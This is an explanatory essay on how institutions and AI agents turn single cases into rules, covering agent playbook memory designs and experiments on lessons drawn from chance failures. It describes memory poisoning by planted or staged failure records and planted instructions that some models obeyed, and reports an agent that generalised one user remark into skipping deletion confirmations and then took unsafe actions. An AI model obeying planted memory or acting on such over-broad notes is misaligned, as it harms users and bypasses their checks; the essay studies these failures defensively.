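# How courts, medicine and armed forces turn single cases into rules, and what AI agents can borrow

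## From a single case to a standing rule

Many of the rules organisations follow began as a report of a single event. A court settles a dispute over a defective car, and later courts apply its reasoning to other manufacturers. A doctor describes an odd reaction to a drug, and some years later a guideline for other doctors includes a warning about it. A patrol reports that its radios failed in a valley, and the army changes its training. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes organisations in general as learning by encoding inferences from their history into routines that guide behaviour. AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by calling software tools, now do something similar. Many write notes on finished tasks and read them before starting the next one.

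Suppose an agent exports the day's sales records each night for a reporting system to pick up. It can use either of two tools, Ellery and Zanric, which do the same work at the same price. Over the last 240 runs of each, Ellery succeeded 202 times and Zanric 145 times. Tonight the agent sensibly uses Ellery, but the server returns an error saying it is temporarily unavailable. The export fails and somebody has to redo it by hand. The agent then writes a note to use the other tool. Tomorrow a new session reads the note and uses Zanric, which fails about two times in five.

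The tools and their records come from a sample task in *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), which tested eleven language models on tasks of this kind and showed them the full run log each time. When the models also saw a lesson from a chance failure, they picked the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs, compared with 0.4% when they saw an irrelevant note instead.

The failed export is a *case*, meaning one reported event and its outcome. A lawsuit, a patient's illness and a firefight are also cases, and a case told as evidence for a point is an anecdote. "Zanric is the better bet for exports" is a *lesson*, a general statement about what to do next time, drawn from one or more cases. A lesson becomes a *rule* once somebody expects later decision-makers to follow it. The agent writes its lessons in a *playbook*, which it reads before later tasks. The risky step is from case to lesson, because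 it generalizes from one night to every night.

### Flukes and planted cases

Suppose Ellery failed only because the server was overloaded for a minute. The case is then a *fluke*, a real case whose outcome was due to chance and does not show what usually happens. The report correctly states when Ellery failed and with what error. The mistake is to infer from that one night what happens every night, and the way to avoid it is to look at more nights.

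A *planted case* is one that somebody invented, staged or selected to produce a particular rule. Suppose the maker of Zanric wants the business. It could slip a record of an Ellery failure that never happened into the agent's memory. It could flood Ellery's server for a minute at export time, so that the run really does fail. Or it could pass on true records of Ellery's failures and leave out Zanric's. Ellery failed in 38 of its 240 runs and Zanric failed 95 times, so a reader who sees only Ellery's failures will draw the wrong conclusion even though every record is true.

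Collecting more cases doesn't help against that last trick, since all 38 point the same way. It is more useful to ask who picked them. More cases do help with a fluke, whereas checking logs and signatures doesn't, because there is no deception to find.

Models differ in which of the two errors they make. Nakayashiki also tested a planted instruction, an unexplained order to use the worse tool on every run. Kimi K3 ignored that order in all 1,024 of its answers, but it picked the worse tool in 12.5% of runs after reading its own lesson from a chance failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the worse tool equally often after a chance failure, and it also followed the planted order more than half the time. Claude Opus 5.5 made neither error. A developer who tested Kimi K3 only with planted orders would have found nothing wrong, though a bare order is not quite a planted case because it comes without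 a story.

### How institutions and agents get from case to rule

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, judges make law while they settle disputes. A trial court hears the evidence and finds the facts. If the losing side appeals, the appeal court mostly leaves the facts alone, decides whether the trial court got the law right, and gives its reasons in a published judgment. That judgment becomes a *precedent*, which later courts must follow or take into account. A later judge can still decline to apply it by pointing to a relevant difference in the new facts, which lawyers call *distinguishing*. A single case can create a general rule. In 1916 the New York Court of Appeals let a car buyer sue Buick for careless manufacture although he had no contract with the company, and consumers in general gained the same right. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, cites that decision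 as a clear example of judges making law. He doubts that the method deserves its good reputation, because a judge has to concentrate on the dispute at hand, which may not be typical of the disputes the rule will govern. Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, finds the warning persuasive but the overall verdict perhaps too severe. American federal courts also require a genuine dispute between real adversaries before they rule, which helps keep out invented cases but does very little to keep out unusual ones.

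Medicine gives the single case far less authority. A doctor who sees something unexpected can publish a case report, which other doctors will read as a reason to look more closely. If the suspicion seems worth testing, researchers run trials, ideally ones that assign patients to treatments at random so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Reviewers then gather all the trials on the question, including those that found nothing, and judge how far to trust them. A panel weighs the benefits against the harms and writes a guideline. The recommendation usually rests on the trials, and the original case report only explains why researchers ran them. Rare harms are an exception, because a trial may be too small to detect them and individual reports may be most of the available evidence.

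Armed forces start from a gap between what people expected and what happened. NATO's *Lessons Learned Handbook* (2022) asks all staff, whatever their rank, to record such gaps as observations. Once analysts have looked for the root cause and proposed a remedy, the organisation has a *lesson identified*. It has a *lesson learned* only when practice has changed, meaning that a commander has approved the remedy, a unit has carried it out and, where necessary, someone has confirmed that it worked. The terms are awkward but useful, because they keep people from counting a well-written report as an improvement. The U.S. Army's *Army Lessons Learned Program* (2017) describes a similar process, from collecting what units learned in training and operations to putting solutions into doctrine and training.

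An agent with a playbook can turn a single case into a standing rule in minutes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed "evolving playbooks", in which the system adds lessons from an agent's successes and errors to a text that later runs read. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes an industrial system in which agents that run experiments on recommender systems read such a document at the start of each session. The document lists dead ends as "DO NOT" directives. Ordinary products have this feature too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps notes for itself by default when it runs on a user's own machine. It decides what to remember, and the first part of the index to its notes loads at the start of every conversation. Anthropic describes the notes as context, not enforced configuration, so a rule in such a playbook has about the force of strong advice.

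AI agents mostly lack anyone else to review the rules they make, whereas a judge has an appeal court above and an officer has a chain of command. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that these systems save a lesson to memory based on the agent's own judgment, with no separate check on whether it is true. One failed or misread run can then become a lasting rule that a later session will treat as established fact.

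### The working parts

Courts, hospitals and armies divide the work differently, but seven jobs recur. The failed export shows what each is for.

Someone has to choose which cases to learn from. An agent that writes a lesson after every failure and none after a success will fill its playbook with reasons to avoid whatever it uses most. Before an observation goes any further, NATO's reviewers ask whether it rests on fact rather than opinion, whether it describes the situation properly, whether an existing lesson already offers a solution, and whether the problem lies in the system rather than in someone's simple error. A reviewer who asked something like the last question about one passing server error would probably not have turned it into a lesson.

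*Authenticating* a case means establishing that it happened as reported. Much of this depends on *provenance*, the record of where a case or lesson came from and who handled it. For the export, the check could be as simple as matching the note against the run log. That would catch an invented failure but not a staged one, because the log of a staged failure is accurate.

*Counting* means comparing the case with others of its kind, including those that came out the opposite way. Tonight's failure takes Ellery from 202 successes in 240 runs to 202 in 241, which is still far ahead of Zanric.

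*Limiting* keeps the rule as narrow as the case that supports it. "If Ellery returns an error, try Zanric before giving up" is quite a good lesson, but it easily turns into "Use Zanric first", which is a bad one. Nakayashiki prints three lessons that moved a model to the worse tool. All three recommended switching tools after an error within a run, and each time the next session applied the advice to its opening choice. A rule can be too broad even when chance played no part in the case behind it. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked an agent to delete some benchmark results and, when it stopped to confirm, told it to go ahead without checking. The agent saved a note that this user does not want to confirm actions such as deletions, although the user had said so only about one small chore. In the high-stakes tasks that the paper prints as examples, agents with notes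 like this one took the unsafe action in ten runs out of ten, and without a note they never did.

*Testing* means trying the rule out before anyone has to follow it, and comparing results with and without it. An agent needs a *verifier*, which checks independently of the agent's own judgment whether a task succeeded. It also needs to watch for *regressions*, failures on tasks it could solve before it added the lesson. Self-assessment is a weak substitute. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a playbook with a careful-looking rule to always supply a concrete answer when closing a task, even though many of the tasks called for no answer. The agent had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful, but the group of lessons that contained it lowered success more than any other group.

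*Approving* is a decision by someone with the authority to make it, preferably not the author of the lesson. In the playbook systems that Pham and colleagues studied, the model that writes the lessons also judges them.

*Withdrawing* removes a rule when the case behind it is discredited or circumstances change. If the Ellery failure turns out to be a fake, someone has to delete the line from the playbook and find any later lessons that the agent built on it. But one of the two systems that Pham and colleagues tested never deletes a lesson from its playbook, and Claude Code's notes stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them.

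### The true warning

All of this makes it harder for a case to become a rule, and sometimes a case should become one. Suppose Ellery's operator had retired the server that night. The error message might look much the same, but the 202 past successes would no longer be a reason to expect the next attempt to work. An agent that dismissed the failure as bad luck would keep failing every night until somebody noticed. NATO's handbook opens with a similar point from the American general James Mattis, who says there is no excuse for losing troops to a problem when a lesson from the month before could have reached their commander in time for training.

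An agent cannot tell from a single failure which of these situations it is in. In half of Nakayashiki's tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and the bad lesson had a fairly small effect. The effect was about four times as large when the log left this open. Part of the larger effect may be reasonable caution, since a recent failure can be a sign of a current fault.

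The two errors also differ in how easily an agent can discover them. An agent that sticks with a broken tool gathers more evidence against its choice with each night's failure, but one that wrongly drops a good tool gets no new evidence that could correct the mistake. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes the underlying loop, in which an agent's decisions determine what it writes down, and what it has written shapes its later decisions. This is a reason to be slow to write a ban when failures do little harm, but a much weaker one when the next failure could kill someone.

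Safeguards against flukes may therefore cause agents to miss real warnings, and how often this would happen is unknown. Nakayashiki tried an instruction that told the model it could record that nothing needed to change. With it, the model chose the worse tool after a chance failure 3.1% of the time, down from 11.6%. But every failure in the experiment was temporary, so the result doesn't show whether the same instruction would also keep an agent from recording that a tool had really broken.

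## How AI agents write and keep lessons

An agent that learns from its own work repeats a loop of seven steps. It carries out a task (the *run*), receives an *outcome signal* showing whether the run succeeded, reflects on the reasons, writes a lesson and stores it. When a new task arrives, it retrieves some of what it has stored, then uses or ignores it. The underlying language model doesn't change. Everything the agent has learned is text that a person could read, although the loop doesn't require anyone to read it.

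Every later step relies on the outcome signal. Sometimes a verifier supplies it, such as a test suite that runs the agent's code or a database that shows whether the sales records arrived. Sometimes a language model judges the run from its record, and this may be the same model that did the work. Some systems don't judge outcomes. The web-browsing agent in *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2025) writes lessons from every run, good or bad, with no separate component to judge which is which. Its success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five realistic websites, was still 33.2% when it learned only from its own runs, compared with 24.3% without lessons. But without a separate judge, a system may store a failed procedure as a recommended skill.

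Even a perfect verifier can detect only that the export failed, not why. In each of the three designs below, a language model has to work out the cause. A run may contain thirty actions, and machine-learning researchers call the task of finding the one that mattered the credit assignment problem. After the failed export, the model identifies the choice of Ellery as the cause, when the real cause was an overloaded server. The model also decides how general to make the lesson.

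Storage is mostly automatic. None of the three designs tests a lesson before saving it. Retrieval varies more. The agent may read its whole store, a search program may pick the entries closest in meaning to the new task, or the model may choose entries itself, as in Liu and colleagues' system. A search can easily miss the one lesson that matters or return one that only sounds relevant. The last step, using the lesson, depends on the model alone, which may follow the lesson, misread it or ignore it.

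### Reflexion: a note before the next attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) described an early version of this loop that later systems still build on. When an attempt failed, the agent wrote a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead, then tried the same task again with that account in its prompt. It kept only its last one to three accounts, because models at the time could read only a limited amount of text at once.

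One of the paper's examples shows that a written lesson may fit the real cause of a failure only loosely. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, picked up the mug, walked to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp from there, which did nothing. Afterwards it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went to desk 1, again picked up the mug first, and switched on the lamp. Knowing where the lamp was helped the agent, but the advice about the order was irrelevant and the agent didn't follow it.

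Notes like this worked well in ALFWorld, where the agent eventually completed 130 of the 134 tasks. A crude hand-written rule made the agent stop and reflect if it had repeated the same action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions. The notes did not help in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the researchers stopped after four rounds without improvement.

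Programming tasks showed the effect of the outcome signal more clearly, because the agent wrote its own tests, up to six for each problem. The share of problems solved rose from 80% with GPT-4 alone to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. The tests largely explain the difference. Programs that passed all the agent's own tests were wrong only 1.4% of the time on HumanEval, but 16.3% of the time on MBPP. In those cases the agent treated the passed tests as success, stopped and submitted a faulty program.

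Shinn and colleagues also tested the method's parts separately on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Adding the tests without the written reflection left the rate at 60%, and adding both raised it to 68%. Adding reflection without tests lowered it to 52%, apparently because GPT-4 couldn't tell when a program was already correct and kept changing it. Asking a model to reflect on its mistakes can therefore worsen its results when it has no evidence about whether it made any.

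A bad note does limited damage in this design because it applies to one task and newer notes soon replace it. Developers still use the design in this form. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a household agent that uses the same loop and keeps up to three reflections, dropping the oldest when a fourth arrives.

### ReasoningBank: different questions after success and failure

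*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for writing lessons that carry over to other tasks. Such lessons are more useful, but a mistake in one can also affect more tasks. After each run, the model that did the task reads the record and labels it a success or a failure, without seeing the correct answer. If it labels the run a success, the system asks it why the approach worked and which strategies would transfer. If it labels the run a failure, the system asks what caused the failure and how to prevent it. The model may then write up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the content. It should avoid tying them to a particular website or query.

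The system then simply adds these lessons to the store. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept this step basic so that any improvement would come from the lessons themselves and not from sophisticated management of the store. When a new task arrives, a search program finds the most similar earlier tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

With this memory, the success rate on WebArena rose from 40.5% to 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lessons from failures contributed to the gain. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both. Adding failures helped much less in two older designs, which store records or routines from successful runs. The success rate rose by about one point in one design and fell by about two in the other.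 A failed run is a poor example to imitate, so learning from it probably requires the separate question about what to avoid.

The judge is the weak point. Its labels were correct for 72.7% of runs on the shopping tasks, so more than a quarter of the runs were handled with the wrong set of instructions. An agent that has failed may then explain why its approach worked. To see how much this matters, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the judge with simulated ones of known accuracy, made by randomly flipping a share of the correct labels. Success rates hardly differed between 70% and 90% accuracy, although perfect labels gave the best result.

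That is only partly reassuring, because real judges don't err at random. The instructions for this judge include the example of an agent that should list a shop's most searched items but never sorts them by number of searches. Its answer may still look good. A judge that misses this mistake once will probably miss it again, and the store of lessons will then fill with the same shortcut. Random flips spread the errors over all kinds of tasks, so the simulation is weak evidence about repeated errors like this.

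Ouyang and colleagues also tried having the agent attempt each task several times and compare the attempts before writing anything. The agent could then notice that a step that seemed to bring success in one attempt was also present in a failed one. On the shopping tasks, the success rate of a randomly chosen attempt rose from 49.7% to 53.0%, but each task took five runs instead of one.

### ACE: a playbook built from small additions

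Reflexion discards old notes, and ReasoningBank retrieves a few at a time. In Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), proposed by Zhang and colleagues, the agent instead keeps one long, evolving playbook with as much detail as possible. A *generator* does the task. A *reflector* extracts lessons from the record and any feedback. A *curator* turns these lessons into short, separate entries, which ordinary software, not a language model, merges into the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often the agent has marked it as helpful or harmful. In the main experiments, one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, played all three roles, so dividing the work did not add an independent opinion.

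The small additions are meant to prevent what Zhang and colleagues call *context collapse*. Some earlier systems asked the model to rewrite its whole memory after every task, and the model sometimes cut too much. In one such run, after sixty steps, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update the model compressed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent would have scored with no memory.

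Zhang and colleagues report that ACE beat competing methods by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial analysis. The agent tasks come from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. Most of the benefit there seems to come from editing the playbook through small additions. The average score on AppWorld's standard test tasks was 53.3% without a playbook, 56.9% with a playbook but no small additions, and 70.3% with both. In another comparison, giving reflection to a separate role added less than two points.

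How well it works depends on the feedback. On AppWorld, the agent can see whether its code ran, and this helped almost as much as also seeing the right answers. The average over all test tasks rose from 42.4% to 57.2% without the answers and to 59.4% with them. In the FiNER benchmark, the model labels items in company filings with one of 139 financial categories, and a wrong label produces no error message. An agent that updated its playbook as it worked scored 76.7% when it saw the correct label after each item and 67.3% when it didn't, compared with 70.7% without a playbook.

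The playbook can still help when it contains a fair number of bad lessons, as long as good ones keep arriving. Zhang and colleagues replaced the usual reflector with one instructed to write harmful advice. When they did this at every fifth step, accuracy on FiNER was 76.1%, about two points lower than with no harmful advice. The agent did worse than it would have without a playbook only when the harmful reflector wrote every reflection.

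### The playbook that grew to 919 entries

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepEdu-F*, followed an ACE agent whose curator could add entries to its playbook but not change or remove them. They trained it on 1,000 FiNER examples, with the correct answers as feedback. The playbook grew steadily to 919 entries. Accuracy on separate validation examples peaked at 56.95% after only 150 steps and had fallen to 6.85% by the end.

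The agent had mostly stopped giving usable answers. Each of the 500 validation examples required four labels. The scoring program could find no final answer in 88 examples at step 150 and in 359 at step 1,000. Over the same period, the number of answers with the wrong number of labels rose from 9 to 94. By step 1,000, the agent therefore failed more than nine in ten examples because of the form of its answers, whether or not it knew the right categories.

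Nguyen and colleagues suspect what they call context pollution, in which irrelevant and competing rules accumulate alongside useful ones until the agent can hardly tell what the task requires. A curator that can only add rules cannot fix this. When it finds that a rule was wrong, it has to add another that contradicts it, and the agent then reads both.

This is plausible, but the run doesn't separate the effect of bad rules from the effect of length. By the end, the playbook was about 147,000 tokens long, and the agent read all of it for every question. That much text might have overwhelmed the model even if every entry had been sound, since the experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small model with around four billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion. Nguyen and colleagues had also switched off ACE's automatic clean-up to compare editing operations fairly,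 and they ran each version only once. The result is therefore stronger evidence against playbooks that only grow than against ACE in its original form.

On the financial tasks, letting the curator merge overlapping entries helped more than any other single operation. It raised accuracy on FiNER's final test from 53.6% to 60.0%. The 53.6% is far above 6.85% because the researchers tested the version of each playbook that had done best in validation and discarded later versions. An agent that updates its playbook during daily work can't return to its best version unless somebody keeps old copies and measures how well they do.

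The same team also checked whether writing a lesson after a mistake prevents similar mistakes. In a run of 500 financial calculation tasks, the agent failed 142 times. Of those failures, 115 resembled at least one later failure, and 17 resembled twenty or more. A language tool measured the resemblance from the agent's own descriptions of its errors. There was no matching count for an agent without a playbook, so the lessons may have prevented some failures, though many others clearly still happened.

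### Whether agents follow their own lessons

Agents may repeat mistakes partly because they pay little attention to what they have written. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested this by tampering with the stored text and checking whether the agent's performance changed. They used four memory systems, including ReasoningBank, and a range of models up to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In different trials, they removed the stored text, swapped it for material about an unrelated task, scrambled its details, or replaced it with meaningless symbols.

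The effect depended heavily on which kind of text they changed. Some systems keep full step-by-step records of earlier successful runs. Damaging these records usually made the agent much worse at its tasks, so it had evidently been relying on them. Damaging the short lessons that the model had drawn from its runs mostly changed little. Larger models did better overall but relied on the lessons no more than smaller ones did.

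ReasoningBank gives the agent only distilled lessons, so full records can't have crowded them out. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks that Zhao and colleagues tried. But replacing them with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols had little effect, and occasionally improved results slightly. Part of the benefit apparently comes from having some text there, whatever it contains. This may also help explain why the accuracy of ReasoningBank's judge mattered so little, since a wrong verdict can't do much harm if the agent hardly uses the resulting lesson.

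The researchers offer three explanations. First, many lessons are too vague to guide a particular action. Second, by the researchers' estimates, the lessons had little influence on the model's output throughout, while the record of the current task had the most. Third, the model often already knows enough to answer factual questions, so even full records of earlier runs make little difference.

Agents do sometimes follow a lesson, but this can make them perform worse. Zhao and colleagues looked at web tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. With Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, most of these failures happened because the lesson drew the agent away from the user's request. In others, the agent relied on an outdated description of a page, or assumed that a step would work and didn't check.

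In Nakayashiki's experiment, lessons from chance failures pushed models towards the worse tool, whereas other agents have been found to ignore their lessons. The difference may be in how specific the lessons were. A note to use Zanric for the export gives an action that bears directly on the next decision, while much of what agents distil from web tasks is closer to general advice about checking one's work. If that is the reason, making lessons more specific will make agents follow them more closely, including the wrong ones.

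When agents read their lessons also affects how well they do. Many read them once, at the start of a task, and others get them again at every step. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same group, tested telling agents that they could look up past experience whenever they wanted guidance. This worked better than either fixed schedule in nearly all the settings tested. The agents tended to look things up at the start of a task and again when they were stuck, for example after several failed searches for an object. The lessons themselves helped somewhat, since success fell by roughly two to five percentage points when agents built on ReasoningBank could ask for lessons but received none.

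Stronger models consulted the lessons less often. Qwen3-32B consulted ReasoningBank about twice per task in ALFWorld, while GPT-5.2 averaged 0.00 consultations there and on the two other benchmarks in that comparison. Because GPT-5.2 practically never read the lessons, they can't have caused any improvement it showed on those tasks. Any such improvement may reflect the absence of distracting advice.

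The agents mostly asked for lessons when the model was unsure what to do next. This reduces reading, but it also means that an agent sees a lesson only if it already has doubts. An agent that is confident about tonight's export will not look anything up, so it will miss both a mistaken note about Ellery and a correct one that the operator has shut the server down.

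## Why one memorable case misleads

One failed export doesn't show whether Ellery's server was only busy or has shut down for good, but the agent can use a short calculation to estimate how likely each explanation is.

### What one failure is worth

Suppose tool A succeeds 90% of the time when it is working, and tool B succeeds 60% of the time. A fails on tonight's run. Before the run, there was a 1% chance that A had broken and would fail every time from then on.

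Imagine 1,000 nights like this one. On ten of them tool A is broken, and it fails on all ten. On the other 990 it isn't broken, but it still fails a tenth of the time, which adds 99 failures. Only ten of the 109 failures come from a broken tool, so when A fails, the chance that it is broken is about 9%.

Rachlinski's *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* gives a well-known medical example. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test for it gives the right answer 90% of the time. Many people think a patient who tests positive has a 90% chance of being ill, but the true figure is about 1%, because false positives far outnumber real cases. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. Counting cases instead of using percentages makes it much easier to avoid.

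Odds are simpler to use for repeated failures. The odds that A has broken start at 1 to 99. A broken tool is ten times as likely to fail as a working one, so each failure multiplies the odds by ten. One failure makes them 10 to 99. Two in a row make them 100 to 99, a chance of about 50%, and three make them 1,000 to 99, or about 91%.

When to switch also depends on how often B succeeds. If *p* is the chance that A has broken, A's chance of success on the next run is 0.9 × (1 − *p*), which drops below B's 0.6 once *p* passes one third. After one failure, A still has about an 82% chance of succeeding, so the agent should stay with it. After two, that chance is about 45%, and the agent should switch. The same rule holds for the real records of Ellery and Zanric, but only narrowly, since after two failures Ellery would have a 60.0% chance of success, against 60.4% for Zanric.

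This assumes that the two tools cost the same, that a broken tool never recovers, that the error message gives no clue, and that ordinary failures are independent of each other. Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. A server that is overloaded tonight may well be overloaded tomorrow, which makes two failures in a row much weaker evidence that the tool has broken for good. Even if failures are independent, an agent that watches a hundred working tools for two nights should expect about one of them to fail both nights by chance.

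The 1% is also a judgment, and the answer depends heavily on it. The agent should wait for a third failure if tools like A break only 0.1% of the time, but switch after the first if they break more than about 5% of the time. An agent that drops a tool after one failure may be reasoning correctly from the belief that tools often break.

### Reports that may be planted

So far the agent has seen the failures itself. Suppose it only reads about them in notes from a source that has a 20% chance of being planted. A planted source always reports a failure, even when none occurred, and an honest one reports the truth.

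If A has broken, the source will certainly report a failure. If A is working, the source may be planted or may be honestly reporting bad luck, so it will report a failure with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. One report therefore multiplies the odds that A has broken by 1/0.28, or about 3.6, instead of ten.

Repeated reports from the same source add little evidence that A has broken. After *n* reports of failure, the multiplier is 1/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1ⁿ). The second term in the brackets shrinks quickly, since an honest source is unlikely to report a long run of failures from a working tool, but the 0.2 stays fixed because a planted source always reports failure. The multiplier can't exceed 1/0.2, or five, so even a thousand reports leave the chance that A has broken below 5%. The agent does learn about the source, which is about 96% likely to be planted after three reports of failure in a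 row.

Reports from separate sources are much stronger evidence. If three sources report one failure each, each report multiplies the odds that A has broken by 3.6, and the probability reaches about 32%. That is just below the one-third threshold at which switching becomes the better choice. A fourth source reporting a failure would raise the probability to about 62%.

| Failures reported | Agent saw them itself | All from one doubtful source | Each from a different doubtful source |
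|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 4.8% | 31.5% |

The last column applies only if the sources are independent. Each must report on a different run, and whether one is planted must not affect how likely the others are to be planted. If Zanric's maker wrote all three notes, they count as one source and the limit of five applies. If three honest colleagues describe the same failed export, their reports count as one failure. This simple model also ignores that a clever planted source would report an occasional success to look honest.

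### Judging a decision by its result

Choosing Ellery was a good decision that turned out badly. People tend to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time, which the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described in 1988 as *outcome bias*. Baruch Fischhoff had shown in 1975 that an outcome also seems more predictable once people know it. Language models may be more susceptible to these effects. Nakayashiki cites a replication of a study on legal responsibility, in which knowing the outcome swayed models much more than it swayed people.

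Nakayashiki's own experiment tested whether the bias survives in written lessons. It used 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index, each with two tools that differed only in their past success rates. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. The better tool would always have stayed ahead after one more failure, so no single result was a good reason to switch tools.

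Each task came with four scripted accounts of a previous run, in which an agent used either the better or the worse tool and either succeeded or failed. Eleven models wrote lessons from these accounts, following slightly adapted instructions from ReasoningBank's published code. A new session of the same model then saw the run log, the previous run's result and a single note, and named the tool it would call first. Nakayashiki published the tasks, prompts and analysis plan before the main run on 9 October 2026, which rules out choosing the analysis to suit the results.

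Neither the news of a failure nor the lesson had much effect by itself. Models that received both chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the news of failure came with an irrelevant note. When the same lesson came with news that the previous run had succeeded, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The study's main measure subtracts the small error rates that followed a success, 0.1% with either note: (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1), or 11.2 percentage points.

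The models could therefore dismiss a failure as bad luck when they saw it next to the log, but many followed the advice once a lesson had turned the failure into advice, possibly because they counted it twice, once in the report of the previous run and once in the lesson. In the arithmetic above, a second failure raises the chance of a broken tool from 9% to 50%, which would make switching correct. Nakayashiki couldn't rule out double counting and suggests testing a note that records the failure without advice.

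The models behind this average differed widely. In six of the eleven, the chance failure clearly affected the next choice. For the other five, the statistical test put the effect below ten percentage points, which doesn't mean there was none. Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose the worse tool in 5.1% of runs after reading a lesson drawn from such a failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

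A lesson could lead a model to switch to the worse tool without naming it. None of the lessons Grok 4.7 wrote from these failures named the worse tool, but the model still switched in 10.5% of runs. In one example, the better tool had succeeded in 155 of 180 runs and the other in 119. Grok wrote in its lesson that the historical success rate was "a weak tie-break, not a health check", and it switched in the next session. The advice sounds prudent, and in other circumstances it might be. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in two thirds of its lessons, but they never led it to switch. In one lesson, it explained that the better tool, given its record, should fail about one run in eight, and recommended keeping it.

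Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The instructions may partly explain why lucky successes had less effect than failures. After a failure, the model is told to reflect on why the run failed and to prefer concrete "recovery procedures", which assumes that something needs fixing. After a lucky success, the log still contains a strong reason to avoid the worse tool. The scripts also differed, because only the agent that used the better tool gave its reason. The experiment didn't test any of these explanations.

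Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions. The first added three sentences telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given only what was known beforehand, and to recommend something different only if it wasn't. This cut the overall rate to 7.5%. The second let the model record that nothing needed to change, and used the same instructions for successes and failures. This cut the rate to 3.1%. The table shows how often the six affected models chose the worse tool after a chance failure.

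| Model | Irrelevant note | Original instructions | "Judge the decision" added | Same instructions for both outcomes, with a no-change option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 0.0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 0.0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | 0.0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
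| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 0.0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |

Neither change did much for Mistral Large 4, and the first did little for Qwen or Kimi, so a developer would have to test a new instruction on the model that will use it. The more successful change also altered two things at once, and it is unclear which of them helped.

The experiment differs greatly from an agent's normal work. In each session, the model read one lesson once and named a tool without running it. A real playbook holds many lessons, and the others might outweigh a bad one or repeat it. Each model read only its own lessons, so the results can't show whether Qwen writes worse lessons than Claude or is more easily influenced by them. The models also had a complete and reliable log. Many working agents don't, and they might follow a bad lesson more often as a result.

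### The case in front of the judge

Schauer worries that a judge will mistake an untypical dispute for a typical one. He bases this worry on psychological research into the *availability heuristic*, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Someone who buys insurance a week after a hurricane will probably overestimate the chance of another in the next ten years. Knowing about this tendency may not help enough, because a first example also works as an anchor, and people adjust away from it too little even when researchers warn them.

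A judge also has to decide the case, and people who concentrate on a task often miss things in plain view. A judge who wants a fair result for the two parties may choose whichever rule delivers it. Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1964. An Alabama official in charge of the police had sued the newspaper over an advertisement by civil rights leaders, and a jury had awarded him $500,000, although the advertisement's factual errors were mostly trivial. The Court ruled that public officials who sue for libel must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

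No other country has adopted this rule. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *The Trouble with Cases*, argue that the Court would almost certainly have written a different one in a more typical case, such as a newspaper accusing a local official of financial misconduct. Their point is that the rule governs all libel suits by public officials, and few of those resemble the one that produced it. They don't claim that the rule is bad.

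Unusual cases can also damage rules that work well. Schauer points out that a rule may give the right result 99% of the time, but if people mostly litigate over the other 1%, judges will think it much worse than it is. They may then keep adjusting a rule they should have left alone.

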